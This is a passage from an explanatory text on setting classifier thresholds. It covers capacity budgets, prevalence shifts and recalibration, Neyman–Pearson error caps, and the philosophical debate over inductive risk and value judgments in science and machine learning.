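If staff can follow up only a fixed number of people, the best rule is a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) proves this, and also proves that an owner with no such limit would choose the same cut-off at some other prevalence. Since the slope of the equal-cost lines depends on prevalence and the cost ratio k together, a different value of k would lead to the same cut-off without a change in prevalence. The limit on follow-ups therefore implies a cost ratio, shown here for the running example.

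| Places for follow-up | Positive people found | False alarms | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 (threshold A) | 90 | 990 | 99 |
| 500 | about 80 | about 420 | about 32 |
| 268 (threshold B) | 70 | 198 | about 14 |

If a hospital cuts its places from 1,080 to 268, the implied ratio falls from 99 to 14, even though nobody has changed their mind about how harmful a missed case is. The lower ratio may still be reasonable, because when places are scarce, a false alarm takes one from somebody else and so does more harm. Whoever sets the budget makes the value judgment. A manager who could pay for the other 812 places but doesn't is treating the 20 people who would be found as not worth the expense.

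A budget also works better as a ceiling than as a target. An owner who sets k at 14 and has 1,080 places should leave 812 of them empty, because flagging another 812 people to fill them would do more harm than good.

Flagging more people than staff can see is worse still. Fraiman and Fraiman assume that staff would then follow up a random selection of those flagged. With only 268 places, staff would find about 22 positive people at threshold A, compared with 70 at threshold B.

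People's limited attention may constrain the choice of threshold. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an alert built by a hospital team that had already seen clinicians lose interest in a system with too many false alarms. To avoid alert fatigue, the team set the new alert's probability threshold at 0.05. It detected 76% of cases, short of the team's 80% target. If the probabilities were calibrated, this threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but the team based it on how many alerts their colleagues would tolerate.

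Flagging as many people as there are places can also be a mistake if people don't always do as the system suggests. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) imagine 100 people and a service with 20 places, given out at random among those who ask. A person asks with a probability of 60% if flagged and 10% otherwise. Flagging the 20 people with the highest scores produces 20 requests on average, but eight come from people who were not flagged and mostly need the service less. Flagging 30 produces 25 requests, and more of the places go to people with high scores. In this example, the expected number of people served who need the service rises only from 14.0 to 14.2.

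The differences were larger in their simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, where commonly used thresholds gave up to 40% less benefit than the best one. Chan and colleagues measure benefit as the number of true positives served, so a false alarm matters only because it takes a place that a true positive could have had. This assumption fits a reminder to book a check-up better than a police stop.

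### Moving a threshold to another population

A threshold that is right for one population can be badly wrong for another with a different prevalence. *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, an appendix to a 2005 US National Academies report on radiation exposure, works through a case in which finding a cancer early adds 0.5 years of life and a false alarm takes away 0.05 years, so k is 10. At 10% prevalence, the equal-cost slope is 0.9, and the best operating point detects 80% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 17%. At 1% prevalence, the slope is 9.9, and the best operating point detects 42% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 1%.

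Suppose a clinic kept the first threshold after moving to the second population. Per 10,000 people, it would miss 20 cancers and raise 1,683 false alarms, for a total loss of about 94 years of life. The right threshold would lose about 34 years, and not screening anyone would lose 50. The clinic would therefore do more harm than if it screened no one, even though its test and its values had not changed.

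The remedy depends on which kind of threshold the clinic holds fixed. If the test works equally well in the new population, a fixed raw-score threshold keeps the same detection and false alarm rates, but changes the implied relative weight of false alarms and missed cases. A fixed probability threshold on recalibrated scores keeps that relative weight but moves the operating point on the ROC curve.

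Recalibration multiplies each person's odds of being positive by the change in the population's odds. If the classifier in the running example moves to a clinic where 10% of people are positive, the population's odds rise from 1:99 to 1:9, so everyone's odds increase elevenfold. A person exactly at threshold B had a 7% chance of being positive and now has about a 44% chance. The owner, who set that threshold because k was 14, has two options for the next 10,000 people.

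| | Keep the raw score | Recalibrate and keep 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | about 93% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | about 13% |
| Misses | 300 | about 70 |
| False alarms | 180 | about 1,180 |
| Implied cost ratio | about 1.3 | about 14 |

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on medical images in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained neural networks for 30 tasks and then varied how common each condition was. Thresholds tuned on the original data stopped being the best as prevalence changed. Applying a cost-based threshold to recalibrated scores kept results close to the best possible. Recalibration, which required only an estimate of the new prevalence, reduced expected costs by 25% on average. Only one of 53 papers that had used the same image collections mentioned recalibration.

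A fixed threshold can also mislead people comparing classifiers. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), diabetes prevalence rose from 21% in the training data to nearly 50% in the test data. At a threshold of 0.5, a new model seemed to beat a standard one on a common summary of precision and detection rate. The advantage disappeared once the standard model also had a threshold chosen for it.

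A fixed raw-score threshold can overload hospital staff with alerts, as happened during the pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) tracked the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, at an alert threshold of 6. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

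Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified. Recalibration might not have spared the nurses these extra alerts, because even with calibrated probabilities, a fixed threshold produces more alerts when more patients are at high risk.

Recalibrating for prevalence assumes that the ROC curve stays the same, which may not be true. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, illustrate this with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Carriers develop the disease only if other causes are also present, and those causes may be more common in one population than in another. In their invented figures, 30% of carriers become ill in a population with an overall prevalence of 10.9%, and 40%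 do in a second population with a prevalence of 17.6%. Applying the original risk to carriers in the second population would predict 30%, while adjusting for prevalence and assuming unchanged detection and false alarm rates would predict 43%. The adjusted prediction is much closer here, but it could be worse with a different mix of causes. Godau and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to test a recalibrated classifier on their own patients as well.

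## Capping one kind of error: the Neyman–Pearson rule

The Neyman–Pearson rule caps one error rate and then makes the other as low as possible. For instance, it might let the classifier flag at most 5% of negative cases and, within that limit, miss as few positive cases as possible. An organisation that can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can still use the rule if it can say how many false alarms it will accept. It doesn't need to know the prevalence either, which makes the rule attractive to a clinic whose mix of patients keeps changing.

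### The 1933 lemma

Neyman and Pearson worked out which cases to flag under such a cap. Let p₁(x) be how common a piece of evidence x is among positive cases, and p₀(x) how common it is among negative cases. Of all the rules with a given false alarm rate, the one with the highest detection rate flags a case when

p₁(x) / p₀(x) ≥ c

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, and c is whatever number makes the false alarm rate equal the cap. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

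Suppose a blood test has four possible results, and a clinic caps false alarms at 5%.

| Result | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Orange | 32% | 4% | 8 |
| Yellow | 35% | 5% | 7 |
| Green | 3% | 90% | 0.03 |

Yellow is the most common result among positive patients, but flagging it alone reaches the 5% cap on false alarms and finds only 35% of those patients. Flagging red and orange instead also reaches the cap, but finds 62%. A result's likelihood ratio is the detection rate gained per unit of false-alarm rate, so the clinic should flag the results with the highest ratios first and stop when it reaches the cap.

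The general proof follows the same reasoning. It compares the lemma's rule with any rival that has the same false alarm rate, ignoring the cases that both rules flag. The cases that only the lemma's rule flags contain the same share of all negatives, s, as the cases that only the rival flags. The first group's cases all have likelihood ratios of at least c, so they contain at least c × s of all positives. The second group's cases all have lower ratios, so they contain no more than c × s. The rival therefore catches no larger share of the positives than the lemma's rule does.

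Two rules with the same cap on false alarms can therefore differ in how often they miss real cases. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, a statistician uses five readings to test whether their spread is larger than it should be, with false alarms capped at 1%. If the true spread has doubled, the best rule, which measures each reading's distance from the known average, misses the change 42% of the time. A rule based on the ordinary sample variance misses it 49% of the time. Neyman and Pearson thought statisticians had probably often used this second rule.

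They also observed that, where one rule is best against every alternative, even exact knowledge of the prior probabilities could not improve the test. That is true once someone has fixed the cap, but it doesn't show that prevalence is irrelevant to whether 5% is a sensible cap. They left the balance between the two kinds of error "to the investigator". In a companion paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), they looked for conclusions that would hold whatever the prior probabilities were. They knew that errors could cost money, though, and a footnote mentions factory inspection as an example.

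### Why a cap set on past data often fails

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) use an example in which the scores of negative and positive cases follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A 5% cap on false alarms puts the threshold at 1.645, so the classifier misses the 36% of positive cases that score below it. The likelihood ratio at a score x is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other rule that meets this cap misses a smaller share of positive cases.

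In practice nobody knows the exact curves, so engineers estimate the threshold from data. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false alarm rate at or below 5%. In about half of the datasets, the true rate at that threshold was above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

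This happens because the threshold is the 95th percentile of a sample, which is about as likely to be below the true percentile as above it. Each dataset had roughly 500 negatives, so most breaches probably exceeded the cap by about a percentage point or less.

Classifiers can exceed their cap by more when engineers use the same data to build them and to set their thresholds. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, simulated cancer tests with a 5% cap on misses. With 100 patients, 100 healthy people and six blood markers, three of them useless, the tests met the cap on the data used to build them but missed 10.6% of new cancers on average. Huang's correction lowered the miss rate to 6.0% but raised the false alarm rate from 44% to 57%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, report that neural networks for identifying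 harmful chemicals can exceed their cap in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments.

Huang's correction aims to meet the cap on average. Liu and colleagues object that a classifier that meets the cap only on average has about a 50% chance of exceeding it, and they prefer a method that keeps this chance small.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues provide such a method for any classifier that produces scores. To cap false alarms, an engineer trains the classifier on the positive cases and half of the negative ones, then scores the other half. The threshold is the r-th lowest of these n scores, and the classifier flags new cases that score above it. The engineer still has to choose r.

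A 5% cap fails if the r-th lowest score is below the true 95th percentile of negative scores. For that to happen, at least r of the n held-out negatives must fall below the percentile. Each has a 95% chance of doing so, which gives

chance of failure = Σ C(n, j) × 0.95^j × 0.05^(n − j), summed from j = r to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The algorithm takes the smallest r that keeps this chance at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the curves or the quality of the classifier.

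The most cautious threshold is the highest score among the n held-out negatives. With a 5% cap, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the cap is then 0.95^n. This first falls below 5% when n is 59, so meeting the cap with 95% confidence requires at least 59 held-out negatives. A 1% cap with the same confidence requires at least 299.

Requiring more confidence that the cap holds means detecting fewer cases, especially in small samples. The median results for the two bell curves at 95% confidence are as follows.

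| Held-out negatives | Held-out negatives above the threshold | True false alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 61% |
| 250 | 6 | 2.7% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 41% |
| Curves known exactly | n/a | 5% | 36% |

The guarantee covers only new negatives that resemble the held-out ones, but it still holds if prevalence changes. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, used this to find posts about real strikes on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censorship makes such posts look rarer than they are. Standard classifiers missed 67% to 100% of them. With a 20% cap on misses, the same kinds of classifier missed 15% to 20%. The theory assumes that censors delete strike posts at random. If they target the most inflammatory ones, as seems likely, the cap holds for the surviving posts but perhaps not for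 all those originally written.

Mislabelled data can make the cap too strict. In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) use the same two bell curves and suppose that 15% of the supposed negatives are really positive. The threshold that flags 5% of the supposed negatives is then 2.52. At that threshold, the classifier flags only 0.6% of true negatives and misses 70% of positives. Their method can recover some of the lost detections if experts supply a safe lower bound on the amount of mislabelling. An ordinary estimate doesn't preserve the guarantee, even if it is right on average.

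### The price inside the cap

Caps appeal to people who don't want to put a number on harm. Huang points out that some consequences of medical errors, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to cost precisely. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) add in *Imbalanced classification* that assigning costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". They mention setting the cost ratio equal to the ratio of common cases to rare ones instead. But this ratio, which Youden's index also implies, depends only on prevalence, not on how harmful each error is.

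A cap on one error rate still implies a cost ratio between the two kinds of error. Neyman and Pearson derived their rule by minimising the false alarm rate minus a multiple of the detection rate, then chose the multiple so that the rule would meet the cap. The multiple sets how large a rise in the false alarm rate a given rise in the detection rate is worth. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) extends this link to problems with several classes and several caps, where each cap has a multiplier that acts as a cost.

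The equal-cost lines on the ROC curve show what the price is. At the best threshold the likelihood ratio equals (1 − π)/(πk), so the implied cost ratio is

k = (1 − π) / (π × likelihood ratio at the threshold)

In the example with two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at 1.645 is 3.63. The 5% cap then has these implications.

| Prevalence | Implied cost ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.14 | A false alarm is 7.3 times as bad as a miss |
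| 1/2 | 0.28 | A false alarm is 3.6 times as bad as a miss |
| 22% | 1 | The two errors are equally bad |
| 10% | 2.5 | A miss is 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 1% | 27 | A miss is 27 times as bad as a false alarm |

As with any fixed raw-score threshold, the error rates stay the same when the share of people who are positive changes, but the chance that someone with a borderline score is positive changes with it. Someone who scores exactly 1.645 has an 88% chance of being positive when two thirds of people are, and a 3.5% chance when 1% are.

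An organisation might adopt a 5% cap because it wants to avoid false alarms, but end up with a threshold that suits someone who considers a miss far worse than a false alarm. In a population of 10,000 with 1% prevalence, the cap permits 495 false alarms and finds 64 of the 100 positive people. If the organisation thought the two errors equally bad, it should set the threshold at about 3.3, which would find about ten of the positive people and cause about five false alarms.

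The implied cost ratio also changes when the classifier improves. Suppose engineers widen the gap between the bell curves from 2 to 3. The cap keeps the threshold at 1.645 and the false alarm rate at 5%, while misses fall from 36% to 9%. At 1% prevalence, the implied ratio rises from 27 to 64. An owner who still thought a miss was 27 times as bad as a false alarm would use part of the improvement to lower the false alarm rate to 2.7%, accepting a miss rate of 14%. The cap gives no credit for that reduction. Taken literally, it treats false alarms as harmless up to the limit and rules out any beyond it, however many more cases would be detected, which is hard to believe of most harms.

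### Caps as rights

A defender of caps can reply that the implied ratio describes the threshold but isn't the reason for it. The reason might be that no innocent person should face more than a 5% chance of being accused, however much others would gain.

Such a right would protect innocent people from facing a higher risk of being flagged because of what other people have done. With the two bell curves, a police force that thinks the two errors equally bad and minimises expected cost would flag 1.8% of the innocent in a town where 10% of the people it assesses are guilty, and 26% in a town where two thirds are guilty. An innocent person in the second town therefore faces about 14 times the risk. With a cap, the risk is 5% in both towns.

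This is a good argument for caps where a flag leads to an accusation or a punishment. It is weaker in medicine, where patients from a high-risk group usually have more to gain from a test and may reasonably want a lower threshold. Caps are also practical, because an organisation can announce one before it knows the prevalence, and outsiders can check that it is being met using only cases that turned out to be negative.

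But such a right doesn't explain why the limit should be 5% and not 1% or 10%. People often choose the number by looking at how it affects the other error. Tong and colleagues do so with data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities. In 60 of the 6,365 records, a state-led mass killing began the following year. Here the worse error is a miss, so they cap misses. They suggest that a 20% cap, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable if political scientists want a false alarm rate of no more than 40%. On these records, that could mean about 2,500 false alarms to catch 48 of the 60 killings. The choice may be sensible, but political scientists who make it have weighed one error against the other.

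They couldn't have chosen a cap below about 7% at that confidence in any case, because holding out half of the 60 killings leaves only 30. A low miss rate is harder to guarantee for rarer disasters because there are fewer cases to work with.

Neyman and Pearson assumed that it doesn't matter which sample an unavoidable error falls on. Their rule therefore caps only the average false-alarm rate, and a classifier can meet the cap while flagging innocent people in one group far more often than in another.

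### Choosing which error to cap

Researchers working on these methods generally use "type I error" for whichever mistake they consider worse, and cap that one. For Tong and colleagues, it is a missed cancer. In Feng and colleagues' example of a spam filter, it would be treating an ordinary email as spam. The choice is a value judgment with large effects. With the two bell curves and 1% prevalence, capping misses at 5% would find 95 of the 100 positive people and cause about 3,600 false alarms. That cap implies that a miss is about 360 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 27 times when the 5% cap applies to false alarms.

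Capping both error rates avoids having to choose which one to cap, but a single threshold may not be able to meet both caps. If the two curves are 2 apart, no threshold keeps both rates at 10%, since each is 16% at the halfway point. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, solve this by leaving cases with middling scores undecided and passing them on for further assessment. Among the cases that receive a decision, their method keeps both error rates under their caps with a chosen probability. As with the umbrella algorithm, this guarantee still holds if prevalence changes.

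An ideal rule for this example, based on the exact curves, would leave 19.4% of cases undecided. Rava and Gang's method, using 500 cases of each kind to set the thresholds, left 42.2% undecided on average. It is also stricter than necessary, since they allowed a 5% chance that either cap would fail, but the observed frequency in these simulations never exceeded 0.5%. They also tested it on data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. A conventional classifier that capped one error rate at 25% had a rate well above 25% for the other, while the new method typically kept both below 25% by leaving some people undecided.

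Whoever assesses the undecided people will also make mistakes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The width of the undecided range also implies a judgment about how bad a referral is compared with an error. In the two-curve example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the ideal rule flags people whose chance of being positive is at least 69% and refers those just below. A flag at that point would be wrong 31% of the time, so if the two errors are equally bad, the rule implies that a referral is about 31% as bad as an error.

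Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory offers an alternative in which the decision maker states the loss from each possible mistake and compares rules by the losses they lead to. Birnbaum (1977) notes that the 1933 testing problem can be seen as a special case of such a decision. A standard example, which Neyman and Pearson used in 1936 and Wald in 1950, is a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample of lamps and must decide whether to sell the batch. The manufacturer can estimate the cost of selling bad lamps or holding back good ones, so a cap on one error rate adds little.

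Wald's minimax rule also works without the prevalence. It chooses the threshold that minimizes the largest possible expected loss. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the rule sets the false alarm rate at five times the miss rate. For the two bell curves, the rates are about 32% and 6%. The rule requires an explicit judgment of the relative harms, but it guards against the worst possible prevalence, which here is about 36%. If the prevalence were really 1%, it would find 94 of the 100 positive people in a population of 10,000 and cause about 3,100 false alarms. Someone who judged the harms the same way and knew the prevalence would choose a threshold that found only 31 of them, with about 63 false alarms.

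## Whether any threshold can be free of value judgments

Expected-cost rules, Youden's index, fixed budgets and caps on error rates all imply a cost ratio between misses and false alarms. More broadly, philosophers of science have long debated whether a scientist can accept any hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be. The main argument that scientists can't is the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence.

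### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version, which has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
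4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Suppose that selling a toxic drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good batch, while selling bad buckles is only four times as bad as throwing away good ones. By the cost formula, a manufacturer should be 99.9% sure the drug is safe before selling it, but only 80% sure the buckles are sound before selling them.

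Before Rudner, people had argued that science involves values because scientists choose what to study and have human biases. Their opponents replied that scientists choose a topic before the science starts, and that good scientists try to keep their biases out of it. As Douglas notes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers had separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, which they held should rest only on reason and evidence. Rudner thought the older arguments were weak, and his own placed a value judgment within justification.

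Rudner's statistical example is the significance level, the risk a scientist will take of rejecting a true hypothesis. Statisticians commonly used 5%, 1% or 0.3%, and Rudner quotes a textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about these values. The right level depends on prevalence as well as the harm of each error, but Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, point out that writers on inductive risk have paid very little attention to prevalence. In the example with two bell curves, the same 5% cap implied very different cost ratios at different prevalences.

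Rudner thought objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, and he did not conclude that science is merely subjective. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before exploding the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

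### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. He argues that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the chance of active virus is 2%, and the doctor would tolerate 0.1% but the vet 5%. If a scientist accepts the batch as safe, the child faces too much risk. If the scientist applies the doctor's standard and rejects it, the monkey goes without a vaccine that was safe enough for the vet. A scientist who reports the 2% lets each of them decide correctly. The problem is worse for a general scientific law, which people may rely on in many decisions with different stakes.

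A developer can follow Jeffrey's advice by supplying calibrated scores instead of labels. Two hospitals that weigh false alarms against missed cases differently can then use the same classifier with different thresholds.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2%, and so has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but counted the objection among the weightiest against his own view. He also conceded that the view does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

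Suppose a developer checks 1,000 patients whom a classifier gave a score of 0.1 and finds that 120 have the disease, rather than the expected 100. If the scores were correct, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 4% of the time. The developer could release the classifier, adjust it or collect more data, and the right choice depends partly on what wrong scores would do to patients. The developer could also publish the test results and leave the choice to hospitals, but any hospital that then used the scores would be treating them as good enough. Rudner's answer to Jeffrey therefore shows that somebody has to judge whether the scores are good enough, but not that it has to be the scientist.

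Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can leave value judgments to others. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments have to make value judgments when they communicate their results. Betz, whose view Kaivanto and Steel summarise, thinks that scientists can avoid judging how much certainty is enough if they state all the uncertainties in their claims. Stating them all seems possible in a long report, but much harder in an alert on a nurse's screen.

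### Standards that serve only the truth

Isaac Levi kept Rudner's first premise and attacked the third. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) sets out Levi's argument. A person can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim, so accepting it isn't the same as choosing to act on it. Acceptance may require a minimum probability, but that minimum could come from shared rules of inference rather than the values of the scientist or a client. Science is then neutral in the sense that a scientist committed to those rules doesn't have to make further value judgments.

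Audi largely agrees and applies the distinction to Rudner's drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug isn't toxic, intend to test it further, and still refuse to support its general use. The scientist judges toxicity as a scientist but decides as a responsible person whether to support the drug's use.

However, it is hard to say what the purely scientific standard would be. Audi describes the lottery paradox, a problem with any fixed minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis. Suppose a scientist accepts every hypothesis that is at least 99.9% probable, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, one of which will win. The scientist then has to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, and also that one of them will win.

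Levi's distinction also gives little help to the owners of most classifiers. When a hospital flags a scan, it acts on a belief about the patient by sending them for a biopsy, and Levi doesn't deny that values bear on decisions about how to act. The distinction fits an astronomer who uses a classifier to compile a catalogue of rare galaxies. But the astronomer must still weigh false entries against missing galaxies, so the threshold implies a cost ratio, even though the errors harm knowledge rather than people.

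Choosing a threshold at random would still involve a value judgment. Magnus (2018) uses the term "randomizer reply" for the suggestion that a scientist who can't decide between two options on the evidence could flip a coin. An engineer could likewise draw a threshold at random, so that nobody's values picked it. But using a threshold of 0.1 means treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and using 0.9 means the reverse. An engineer who let a lottery choose between them for cancer patients would be making a bad value judgment.

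### Value judgments in building a classifier

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that values affect a classifier before anyone sets its threshold. The training data never determine a single best model, so developers have to choose what kind of formula to fit and how heavily to penalise each type of error. In Karaca's example, a bank that prioritises growth treats refusing a good customer as the worse mistake, while a cautious bank treats lending to a bad one as worse. If each bank trains with its own penalties, they will get different classifiers from the same data. Training with equal penalties still involves a value judgment, because it produces the classifier with the fewest errors, which is best only if the two errors are equally bad.

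Karaca concludes, contrary to Jeffrey, that developers must consider social values when they build such models. But Karaca agrees with Jeffrey about one stage of the work. Comparing a model's predictions with the true classes of test cases is "purely epistemic", meaning it concerns only what is true. Deciding whether the model fits well enough to use, however, depends on values.

The argument is strongest for classifiers like the one in Karaca's main example, which gives the bank only a decision to accept or reject, without a probability. Training sets the threshold, so the developer has to include the costs at that stage. Karaca mentions in a footnote that other classifiers produce probabilities. For those, a developer can follow Elkan's advice and apply the costs after training, which is much the same division of labour as Jeffrey's. Karaca's claim still holds for models too simple to represent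 the true probabilities.

In *On Predicting Recidivism*, a paper on tools that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, Biddle (2020) argues more broadly that machine-learning systems involve values in much the same way as human decisions do, because their developers have to make trade-offs. Biddle adds that these trade-offs can affect some people much more than others. The paper discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about using a company's proprietary prediction tool in sentencing. If a company keeps its method secret, a judge may be unable to find out what trade-offs its developers made.

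### What developers still decide when they supply scores

A developer who supplies scores leaves the threshold to the user, but has already made at least two other choices that affect who gets flagged.

One is the training loss, the measure of error that the training process tries to minimise. A common choice is squared error, which is (1 − p)² for a positive case with a score of p, and p² for a negative one. Both can be written as sums over thresholds t:

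(1 − p)² = ∫ 2(1 − t) dt, from t = p to 1

p² = ∫ 2t dt, from t = 0 to p

A positive case is a miss at every threshold t above its score, and the first formula assigns each of those misses a penalty of 1 − t, apart from the constant factor of 2. A negative case is a false alarm at every threshold up to its score, and the second formula assigns each false alarm a penalty of t. The ratio of the two penalties, (1 − t)/t, is the threshold's implied cost ratio. Squared error therefore adds up the harm from errors at every possible threshold, giving all thresholds equal weight. Only a tenth of thresholds have an implied cost ratio above 9.

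Log loss, another common measure, gives more weight than squared error to thresholds near 0 and 1. Relative to thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, those between 0.01 and 0.1 count about five times as much under log loss as under squared error. If the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data, both measures lead to the same scores. Otherwise, the choice of measure affects where the scores are most accurate. A hospital with a threshold of 0.02 might then be better off with log loss, even if the developer didn't consider its patients when choosing the measure.

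Developers also decide what counts as a positive case. According to Kaivanto and Steel, in 2000 Douglas extended the argument from inductive risk to earlier steps in research, such as deciding whether to record a sample as a malignant tumour. Suppose that of 100 patients with similar scans, eight clearly have cancer and six have borderline growths. A classifier trained to count borderline growths as benign would give each of these patients a score of about 0.08, and one trained to count them as malignant would give about 0.14. A hospital with a threshold of 0.1 would flag none of the 100 patients if it used the first classifier and all of them if it used the second.

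The choice may matter even more in criminal justice. "Reoffending" could mean a new arrest for any offense or a new conviction for violence, and the same person might have a 40% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. Both scores could be perfectly calibrated, but a judge who read the 40% as a risk of violence would be badly misled.

Some developers show users bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high" risk, instead of numbers. Each boundary between bands is a potential threshold. If the "high" band starts at 0.3 and judges detain everyone in it, the implied cost ratio is about 2.3, and the developer has in effect chosen it. Showing the number as well would return that choice to the judges, but the developer would still have chosen the training loss and what counts as reoffending.

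### Whether one ratio can express what is at stake

Even if somebody has to choose a threshold, a single cost ratio may leave out much of what matters morally.

Adding up harms with a cost ratio leaves out who suffers them. Suppose the owner in the running example classifies the same 10,000 people ten times at threshold A, causing 9,900 false alarms in total. These could affect each of the 9,900 negative people once, or the same 990 people ten times each. The total cost is the same if every false alarm counts equally, but the second case seems much less fair. The owner could count a person's tenth false alarm as worse than the first, but then the cost ratio would differ from person to person, as it did between small and large credit card payments, and one threshold would no longer suit everyone.

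Some harms may also violate rights that no total of benefits can outweigh. Many people believe that a court must never knowingly punish an innocent person, however many crimes this would prevent. If that view applied to every risk of punishing an innocent person, the cost ratio would be zero and the threshold would be 1, so no court could convict anyone without complete certainty. A more workable version is a right not to be punished on weak evidence. This sets a minimum threshold, f, and the court then uses

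t = the larger of f and 1/(1 + k)

The costs of the two errors can raise the threshold above f, but they can't lower it.

A different objection is that doing harm may be worse than failing to prevent it. Police who handcuff an innocent student cause harm, while a detector that misses a gun fails to prevent harm by somebody else. The cost ratio k can allow for this difference. If doing harm is five times as bad as failing to prevent an equal harm, k is 1/5 and the threshold is about 83%. But k then depends on who causes the suffering as well as how much people suffer. The distinction matters most when a false alarm means killing a bystander. It seems weaker for a school, which has a duty to protect its pupils, and for a hospital whose patients have agreed to the risk of an unnecessary biopsy.

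Finally, the two harms may not be comparable. An official might be unable to say whether one assault is worse than 20 innocent people each spending a night in a cell. If the official thought them equally bad, 19 people in cells should seem less bad than the assault. The official would probably still be unable to say, which suggests that the official doesn't consider the original harms equal. More thought might narrow the range of reasonable cost ratios without reducing it to one number. If any ratio from 10 to 50 is reasonable, any threshold from about 2% to 9% is defensible, and the formula can only rule out thresholds outside that range.

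### What an implied ratio proves

A defender of the single ratio can respond to all of these objections by arguing that people have to use some threshold, whatever they believe about rights or incomparable harms, and so they act as if some cost ratio were correct.

Anyone who applies one threshold to calibrated scores makes the same decisions as someone minimising expected cost with the ratio that threshold implies. Even someone who can't compare the harms has a good reason to apply the same threshold to similar cases. A parole board might keep one prisoner with a 3% chance of committing an assault and release another with an 8% chance, though the cases are otherwise alike. If the board reversed both decisions in 100 such pairs, it would detain the same number of people but, on average, prevent five more assaults and needlessly detain five fewer people. That is better regardless of how the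 harm of needless detention compares with the harm of an assault.

People may choose a threshold out of convenience or inertia, as several philosophers cited by Kaivanto and Steel have observed, so the reply doesn't show that anyone believes in the implied ratio. It also doesn't show that the harms are comparable. Someone with two very different job offers has to take one or neither, but the choice doesn't prove that one job was better.

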